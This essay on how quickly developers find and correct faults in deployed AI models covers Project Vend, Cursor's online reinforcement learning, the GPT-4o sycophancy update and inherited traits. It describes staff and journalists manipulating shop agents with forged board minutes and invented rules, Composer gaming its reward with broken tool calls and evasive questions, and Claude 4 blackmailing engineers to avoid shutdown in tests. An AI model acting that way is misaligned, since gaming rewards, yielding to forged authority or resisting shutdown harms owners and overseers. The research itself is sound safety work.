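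In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its automated testing had found a new class of prompt injection attacks, and that it had responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. The testing system is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find attacks that unfold over many steps. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI uses records of successful attacks both to train the agent and to improve the monitoring and safety instructions. So improving the safeguards doesn't have to replace retraining the model. Because OpenAI staged these attacks itself, it could penalise the agent's failures without waiting for a customer to lose anything.

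This addresses much of the concern about attacks that a developer already recognises. In the gym example, the filter would record 380 bad acceptances a week, each with the offer that prompted it, which is better training material than 400 complaints. But its records would omit the 20 that got past it, and those may well be the unusual ones. A model trained only on the blocked cases learns to refuse what the filter already stops, which is still useful wherever the model runs without the filter.

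Someone also has to decide to use the records. If the business that owns the assistant runs the filter, the developer may never see them. And once losses have fallen to 2 a week, the engineers have more urgent things to do. If the fix was a prompt, the developer can train the model to behave the same way without the prompt, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 not to overwrite users' work. But the developer has to remember that the prompt was compensating for a fault in the model.

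### Project Vend

Anthropic used several of these remedies on an agent that its own employees were openly exploiting. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the experiment, in spring 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shop, which consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The system prompt told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack.

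Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its largest loss came from buying a large batch of them and selling them for less than it had paid. It also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

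One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item has to be priced a third above cost to break even. Claudius agreed that the employee had made an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius resembles the shopping assistant in Grace's example, which weighed money differently from one offer to the next.

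Anthropic suspected that training had made Claude too willing to do what people asked. For the near term, though, it recommended stronger prompts, better tools and structured reflection on how the business was doing, none of which changes the weights. It also mentioned reinforcement learning that would reward sound business decisions, but only as a longer-term possibility. This order is reasonable, since a prompt can be rewritten in an afternoon.

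For phase two, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added tools. *Project Vend* (2025), the December follow-up, says Anthropic still had not trained any model specifically as a shopkeeper or added classifiers to catch manipulation. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. It could not pay for its own purchases directly, so it always had to check with a person before buying. It also had a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

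The shop expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the company's chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a steady weekly profit from October.

After Seymour became the shop's manager, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anyone counting only discounts would have concluded that the fault was nearly gone. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money in spite of Seymour, and pointed out that Seymour and Claudius were the same underlying model.

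The two agents missed the same things. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. Both agents were keen until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. Claudius had also been easy to mislead during the vote on what to call its new manager. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for that name. When someone then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to step in and give the job to Seymour, as they had already planned.

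### Better models, better tools or bored customers

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same period and kept adjusting them, so the profits don't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would have required running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones.

Claudius could not easily see its costs, which made it hard to reliably avoid selling below them, so the new inventory display probably explains part of its improvement. Collecting payment in advance protects a shop from customers who order something unusual and then refuse to pay, whatever model runs the shop. Clothius, a separate agent for custom merchandise, made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

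Anthropic said that making Claudius follow procedures was among its most effective changes. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying, so it tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones. Anthropic also credited better prompts with reducing unwise discounts. These changes could have improved the results even if the weights had stayed the same, although a more capable model may also be better at following a procedure.

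The evidence that better models help comes mainly from simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a virtual vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The news site Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, starting with $500, finished with just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Both models faced the same task, so the choice of model evidently matters. But neither ran the shop in phase two, and a higher balance could come from better purchasing as well as from resisting manipulation.

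Real losses can also influence training indirectly through Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs designed using lessons from real deployments. A developer that trains its next model on simulations like this one could correct a fault first seen in an office shop without using the shop's records. An outsider would then find it very hard to tell whether or when the penalty for the tungsten cubes had arrived.

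Anthropic says its employees, who were Claudius's customers, had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. This lowered the number of attempts in the equation for losses, so a drop in discounts doesn't necessarily mean that Claudius had become harder to persuade.

Anthropic therefore took the experiment to new customers, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper's report, republished by the Greek site To Vima, describes a version with Sonnet 3.7 and then one with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour. The Sonnet 3.7 version followed its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Once nearly 70 journalists had joined, one persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

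The newer version refused price cuts for a while. Then a journalist produced forged minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents complied, and everything was free again. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the newer model, because the supervisor was added at the same time and the journalists had already had a week's practice. But it suggests that the profits in Anthropic's offices depended partly on who the customers were. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said the agent had fewer guardrails than the models the company gives its customers, so an ordinary deployment might have done better.

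By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the office machine had done so well within six months that it had become slightly boring. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that another Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper from *Fortune* journalists. This does not necessarily show progress since the forged minutes. The journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, and Petersson took the letter as a test of whether an AI would supply illegal goods. Claudius had already refused requests for sensitive items in phase one, when it was giving tungsten away.

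### Bargains nobody complained about

Claudius's customers boasted about their bargains in messages that Anthropic could read. In ordinary trade, the person who loses may not know there is anything to report.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a market where AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the participants about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. In two of the four parallel runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed. They exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

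For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Added together, these make the price $5.13 higher when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells the same item to Opus, which is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

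Instructions did not make up for the weaker model. Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold, what they sold for or what the agents paid. A prompt had helped Claudius stop handing out discounts, but Anthropic had seen that habit and could describe it, whereas an instruction to bargain hard doesn't identify which of the agent's habits is losing money.

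The participants did not seem to notice. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages are weak evidence, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. Satisfaction is a better measure. On a 7-point scale, people with Opus rated their deals 0.217 points higher than people with Haiku did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

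Anthropic also asked people to rank the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time. With only 28 people, at least 20 had to prefer the Opus run for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold. Some participants may well have sensed a difference that the experiment was too small to detect.

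They also had more information than most customers would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs before they answered. Someone selling a bicycle through an agent sees only one price, so a seller who gets $38 has no way of knowing that the bicycle sold for $27 more in the other run.

None of this shows that Haiku was incoherent, since an agent with coherent preferences can still be a poor haggler. But a money pump that takes a few dollars at a time would be just as hard for its victims to notice, particularly if the trades were spread over several months and each looked reasonable.

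Unreported losses can greatly lengthen the lag. Suppose 1,000 people a week get worse terms because of the same weakness, and one in 10,000 of them realises it and complains. The developer receives its first complaint after ten weeks on average. If it investigates only after 20 complaints, it starts after about 200 weeks, by which time it has probably retired the model. If nobody ever notices, the first term in the lag, and therefore the whole lag, is infinite.

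A developer can find such losses without waiting for complaints by having different models trade the same goods, as Anthropic did. This takes many trades, and Anthropic's price estimates used 782 deals across the four runs. Those estimates show how much money Haiku lost, but the developer would still have to find out which bargaining moves caused the loss before it could train against the weakness.

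## What changes when models are retrained within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has retrained some of those models several times a day on its users' reactions. When a programmer rejects a bad suggestion, the editor records the rejection, and software turns it into a penalty in the next round of training. If the reward measures a fault, Cursor's staff don't have to notice and diagnose it before the model is penalized, which removes the stages of the delay that depend most on people.

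### From a rejected suggestion to new weights

Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the model's reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so showing nothing scores higher whenever p is below 25%.

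Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the new model mostly dropped suggestions they would have rejected.

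Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026) dates to 26 March. Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, it deploys the checkpoint and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

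Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time. With the improved model, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many cycles these gains took.

Cursor had already trained Composer in simulated coding environments, but it found the user much harder to simulate than the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that the model can also sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in each. A developer who penalises behaviour in simulation may therefore miss the behaviour that customers encounter.

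Composer's lag is about five hours by the strict definition, since the next checkpoint has already had some training against the fault. But one update may barely change the behaviour, because the signal is noisy and needs large batches of data. If a gym's trick works on a shopping assistant 40% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of acceptance by 0.9, the acceptance rate would fall below 1% after 40 updates, or a little over eight days. The first corrected release took 210 days when a new model came out every 60 days and people had to notice and diagnose the fault.

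### Fresh and stale data

Short cycles also improve training because more of the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the same version of the model that the developer is updating. The usual method of reinforcement learning assumes that all its data are on-policy. It averages the update R · ∇ log p(action), where R is the reward, over many actions, and the average is correct only if the current model took those actions. If an earlier version took them, with probabilities q instead of p, the developer has to multiply each term by p/q.

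Suppose the version that produced the data accepted the gym's offer 40% of the time, and the current version accepts it 4% of the time. A thousand old conversations contain 400 bad acceptances, where the current model would produce about 40. Without the correction, training overweights bad acceptances tenfold. It may keep penalizing them after the fault has nearly gone, until the assistant refuses good upgrades as well. Multiplying by p/q, here 4%/40%, corrects this by counting each old acceptance as a tenth.

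The correction works much less well for a new fault. If the current model pays for free trials 20% of the time and the old one did so 1% of the time, the thousand conversations contain only ten examples. Each has to count twenty times, so the estimate depends on ten customers. If the old model never paid for a free trial, the correction can't help because there are no examples to count.

A similar problem occurs in simulated training, because a long task can outlast several updates. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company sends new weights to the machines while they are working on a task, so the later steps come from a newer model.

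Fresh data make credit assignment (working out which actions led to a good or bad result) easier, but they don't solve the problem for long tasks. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one is to a tool that doesn't exist, it may still finish the job, and the mistake hardly affects its final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a remedy. The company inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and records the model's new probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities at that step without the reminder. This requires knowing which step was wrong, and a money pump may have no single wrong step.

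### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to protect its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. On a hard task most proper attempts fail, and each failure makes that kind of attempt less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so as proper attempts become less likely, broken calls become more likely.

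Tab can avoid a probable loss by showing nothing, which scores 0. Cursor intended this for cases where Tab's confidence was low. Composer had accidentally learned to avoid losses in a similar way, by making broken tool calls. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

The second failure was harder to recognise because Cursor wanted Composer to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous requests. But Composer also learned to ask when an edit looked risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The reward never made asking worse than editing, so without a fix Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor saw the decline in its monitoring and altered the reward function to stop it.

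In both cases the fast loop was strengthening the fault. Each correction had to wait until someone noticed the pattern and traced it to the reward, so the slow stages of the lag returned. Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to finish their work object to them, whereas a model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but users are less likely to complain about a polite question, and monitoring exposed that problem. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulation. During Composer 2.5's training, Cursor's monitoring agents found that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

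### Other systems that change quickly

Few other companies have described anything as fast for a language model in public use. *From weeks to a day*, by Saberidokht, describes Airbnb's same-day process for repairing known bugs. Engineers train a "micro adapter", a small set of weights added to the existing ones, in less than an hour on a single GPU. They check that it hasn't damaged anything in areas that experts have reviewed, send uncertain outputs to people, and release it to a small share of traffic with automatic rollback. The adapter shortens the lag because it changes how the model behaves for everyone who receives it, but the process can start only after somebody has found the bug.

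Testing had been a large part of Airbnb's delay. *Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) reports that the team couldn't quickly tell whether a change had helped. The AI judge that scored the answers drifted by about 1% between runs on identical data, while real improvements were often only 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each score and reuses it when the same answer recurs.

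Recommendation systems have a closer equivalent to Cursor's loop. *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (Dalal, 2026) describes models on a short-video platform that train continuously. They recommend popular videos, people watch them, and training on the resulting data leads the models to recommend popular videos again. Pinterest has changed a search model's weights without a training signal. In *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026), an AI agent edits the weights directly and keeps the edits that test well. Users saved 8.4% to 10.7% more items from the edited source.

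The evidence about xAI's Grok 4.20 is thinner. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deployment, feedback, learning and validation, and BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reports that Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades in March. It is unclear whether each upgrade changed the weights or only the prompts and tools around them.

Unlike retraining, memory features leave a chatbot's weights fixed. They save notes about a user and add them to later conversations as text. If a customer's assistant records that the gym tricked it, that customer may be safe next time, but everyone else's assistant is as easy to trick as before. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes increased ChatGPT's flattery, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a research system that combines the two approaches by extracting lessons from conversations, training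 them into the weights and redeploying the model to collect more.

Cursor may no longer run its own loop in the same form. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor had become Grok Build by December. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.6 in August. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, describes supplementary training, then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention training on live use.

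### When the exploiter supplies the reward

Cursor's users are mostly the people Composer works for, so their reactions are a reasonable guide to whether it has served them. A shop's agent works for the owner but talks to customers. Their reactions are a less reliable guide to whether it has served the owner, because a customer who talks it into an unwise discount, as Anthropic's employees did with Claudius, is likely to be pleased.

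Suppose the shop pays $15 for an item and lists it at $20, and a customer offers $12. If the agent agrees, the shop loses $3, and 90% of customers give a thumbs-up while the rest give a thumbs-down. If it refuses, half the customers buy at full price, for an average profit of $2.50, but only 30% give a thumbs-up and the rest give a thumbs-down. Counting a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the average reward is 0.8 for the discount and −0.4 for the refusal. Training on these ratings makes the agent more likely to give the discount, even though it costs the owner an average of $5.50 more than refusing.

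More frequent training makes this worse. If the agent starts by agreeing 5% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds by 1.1, it will agree half the time after 31 updates. With an update every five hours, that takes six and a half days. Training responds to the exploitation quickly, but by rewarding it rather than penalizing it. A developer that trained on the same ratings every two months would at least have time to look at the accounts before the next update.

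Quick retraining works better when people other than the exploiter can see what happened. In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk said that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to CBS News. xAI said that X's millions of users helped it quickly identify where the model's training needed improvement. Grok's posts were public, so people who hadn't prompted them could object. Customers' conversations with a shop's agent are usually private, so the only person able to rate the agent may be the customer who got the discount.

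### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already trained a flattering version of GPT-4o partly on users' approval, although it was updating the model every few months and not every few hours. It began rolling out this version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including newer data and better use of memory, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

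The tests before launch did not stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery, and its standard behaviour tests generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI followed the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward, so a flattering model would do well on both the reward and the test.

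The users who liked ChatGPT's flattery were not trying to take anything from anyone, so this was not exploitation in the usual sense. ChatGPT was meant to serve these users, yet their ratings led training away from their interests. A customer who wants free stock has a stronger reason than they did to reward the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI could roll the update back within days because the change came all at once. A model on Composer's schedule would have been updated about 14 times between the Friday the rollout finished and the Monday the rollback began. If each update had made it slightly more flattering, users might not have noticed a sudden difference, and the developer would have had to decide which version to restore. LLM Daily (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o itself on 13 February 2026, following concerns that it was still too sycophantic.

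### Waiting for the outcome

A developer can respond by basing the reward on what happens to the principal, the person or business the model works for, instead of on how the user feels. Sometimes this adds no delay. The shop knows what it paid for the item, so it can calculate its profit as soon as the sale goes through. If the reward is the customer's rating plus k times the profit in dollars, giving the discount earns 0.8 − 3k and refusing it earns −0.4 + 2.5k. Refusing earns more when k is above about 0.22. Below that, training still favours the discount even though the reward includes profit.

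Other losses take longer to appear. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which it can't measure on the day of the conversation. One of Cursor's measures, whether an edit stays in the codebase, also takes time to measure. In the gym example, the owner of the shopping assistant may be pleased with each upgrade and realise only from a monthly statement that the upgrades together have cost money.

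If the developer waits 30 days for that statement, the lag for this fault is at least 30 days, however quickly the developer can train. That is still much shorter than 210 days. But a model that updates every five hours will have changed 144 times by then, and the data will no longer be on-policy. A habit that became 2% more common with each update would be about 17 times as common as when the assistant made the purchases. The developer could keep the weights fixed for the month, which would keep the data on-policy but give up the fast cycle.

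Longer tasks create a similar delay. Composer's users usually responded within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and ask for feedback every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will be judging a finished result. Cursor has since trained Grok 4.7 with an emphasis on problems that take many hours.

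A developer could try to avoid waiting for an outcome by training a second model to predict it and using the prediction as an immediate reward. Such predictions can go out of date quickly. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured how often a predictor rewarded proposals that were worse than their group's average. When the predictor stayed fixed while the proposing model kept learning, this error rose from 18% at step 16 of training to 55% at step 128. When the researchers kept updating the predictor, the error stayed between 30% and 36% at the steps they reported.

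*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates its predictor every few hundred training steps, using an expert model's grades of answers from the latest version of the model being trained. The expert model can grade an answer as soon as it exists. But when a model buys a gym membership, the cost doesn't appear until the next month's statement, so a predictor of that cost would always be learning from purchases made by a model at least a month old.

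## What a successor model inherits from the one before it

Each new checkpoint of Cursor's Composer starts from the weights of the previous one, so it keeps nearly everything that checkpoint had learned. A new flagship model may start from different weights altogether. It can still inherit faults and corrections, because developers reuse training data, reward models and written rules, and because new models learn from text that earlier models wrote.

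Carry-over is the share of a model's dispositions, including corrected ones, that its successor inherits. Suppose a correction cuts the rate at which the shopping assistant accepts the gym's trick from 40% to 4%. The assistant's successor accepts it 13% of the time, while an otherwise identical model that inherited nothing from the assistant would accept it 40% of the time. The carry-over of the correction is (40 − 13)/(40 − 4) = 75%. If the comparison model also accepted the trick 13% of the time, the carry-over would be zero, and something else would explain the successor's good behaviour. Companies have little commercial reason to train the comparison model, so most of the evidence comes from small experiments.

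### Continuing from the last checkpoint or starting again

A successor model inherits most directly through the weights. If a developer trains a deployed model further, the successor starts with all the old model's faults and corrections, and keeps those that the new training doesn't change.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow stronger as they pass through many generations of models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They used Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and seven traits: mystical effusiveness, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. They trained an initial model on a few examples of one trait. This seed model then generated training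 data for the next model, which generated data for the one after that. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's score.

In the main imitation experiments, each cycle started again from the initial model and fine-tuned it on text from the previous cycle's model, so only that text passed from one model to the next. Traits mostly persisted or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. With larger amounts of data, the mystical trait stayed roughly level, in one experiment for 20 cycles. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

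Roe and colleagues then tried to repeat some of the cases in which fine-tuning on answers had made a trait grow. When they kept the original seed model and changed only the random choices made afterwards, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in 1 of 170. The second figure is lower partly because some retrained seed models never acquired the trait, since adding or removing two examples could change whether a seed model showed hopelessness strongly or hardly at all.

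Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))]).

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave that answer at the start of the cycle. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model.

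When each cycle continued from the last checkpoint, traits grew under a wide range of settings. Optimism and mysticism sometimes became extreme, misanthropy increased moderately and misalignment barely changed. Traits grew much less often when each cycle restarted from the initial model. They did so only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then the growth stopped after the second cycle.

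Suppose one cycle of preference training can raise a trait by 10 points from wherever the cycle starts. A developer who always restarts from the initial model gets a model 10 points above it every time, while one who continues from the last checkpoint gets 10, then 20, then 30. Imitation doesn't raise the trait this way, because a model that copies its teacher perfectly ends up where the teacher was. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they continued from the last checkpoint but trained the model to imitate documents, so continuing isn't enough by itself.

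Growth usually made the writing worse. One optimistic model ended up producing little except lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. The models given continual preference training wrote shorter and shorter sentences but mostly remained readable, so a developer could more easily release one by mistake.

The experiment assumed that the latest model's answers always win. Real users may not always prefer them, but Roe and colleagues point out that users may consistently reward sycophancy, as they seem to have done with GPT-4o. A correction could also build up this way. If owners kept preferring the assistant that turned down more upgrades, the assistant might eventually turn down good ones. Restarting from an older model would prevent that but would also discard any correction that exists only in the newer weights.

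### Traits hidden in a predecessor's answers

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper that applies population genetics to AI models, notes that such text makes up over 98% of the data in some documented alignment pipelines. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the answers of 105 models, notes that DeepSeek, for example, trained its commercial chat model v3-0324 on the outputs of a related reasoning model.

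Developers often choose which of an earlier model's text to train on by whether it is correct. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay about how present models may shape later ones, describes companies running a model on problems with checkable answers and adding the successful attempts to a later model's training data. One might expect a good solution to a mathematics problem to contain nothing about the model's unrelated behavior, such as how it bargains with gyms.

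In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that those outputs never mention, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves owls, and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the prompt about owls, yet afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

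Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the shared starting point. A simplified version assumes that the teacher differs from the starting weights by a small change d. Its outputs on the number prompts then differ by about Jd, where J records how small changes in the weights affect those outputs. A student that takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's changes its weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

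d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. To the extent that the student moves along the teacher's direction at all, it moves towards the teacher, even though the prompts concern only numbers. A student with a different base has a different J, so nothing guarantees that its change will produce the same trait.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some, but it was usually much weaker than transfer within the same model. They used small Pythia models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among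 those runs. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, this happened in 19% of runs, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, which restricts each update to a few directions. The system prompt mattered too. They trained one student under a prompt calling it ChatGPT. With that prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with a prompt calling it Qwen. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

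Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the transfer of hidden traits is an artefact of adapters. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. A student with the most restricted adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But penalties that kept the weights near their starting values also strengthened the transfer, as did more unique examples. Training all the weights required far more data to produce the effect, and Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with this method. So a developer can't assume that training all the weights, or keeping a model close to its base, will stop a hidden trait from passing to a successor.

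A successor might inherit a correction this way as well as a fault. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher model that had learned to count letters could improve a student's counting through answers on other subjects. In the most successful setup, a student with the same base model as the teacher rose from about 27% accuracy to 59.8%. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting. If a corrected assistant writes a successor's training data, some of its caution about circular trades might therefore pass to the successor unnoticed, mainly when the two share a base model. The researchers did not test caution about trades in these experiments.

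Using a different base model protects the student less when it learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word or fragment. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of that signal was explicit, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. Leaving the names out greatly reduced the transfer in the experiments that tested this.

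### Old training data and old reward models

A developer that starts from a new base model can still reuse the examples and rewards that shaped the old model. OpenAI's reused fine-tuning examples passed the habit of mentioning goblins on to GPT-5.5. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes the company as warning that reused preference data can also spread a rewarded habit.

Good correction data can also stop being enough when models start doing a different kind of work. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all the safety training had been ordinary chats without tools. That had worked for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting, but the tests asked Claude to act on its own with tools.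 Anthropic then added tool descriptions to the old training environments and varied the system prompts, without changing the users' requests. Bad behaviour in the tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for those requests.

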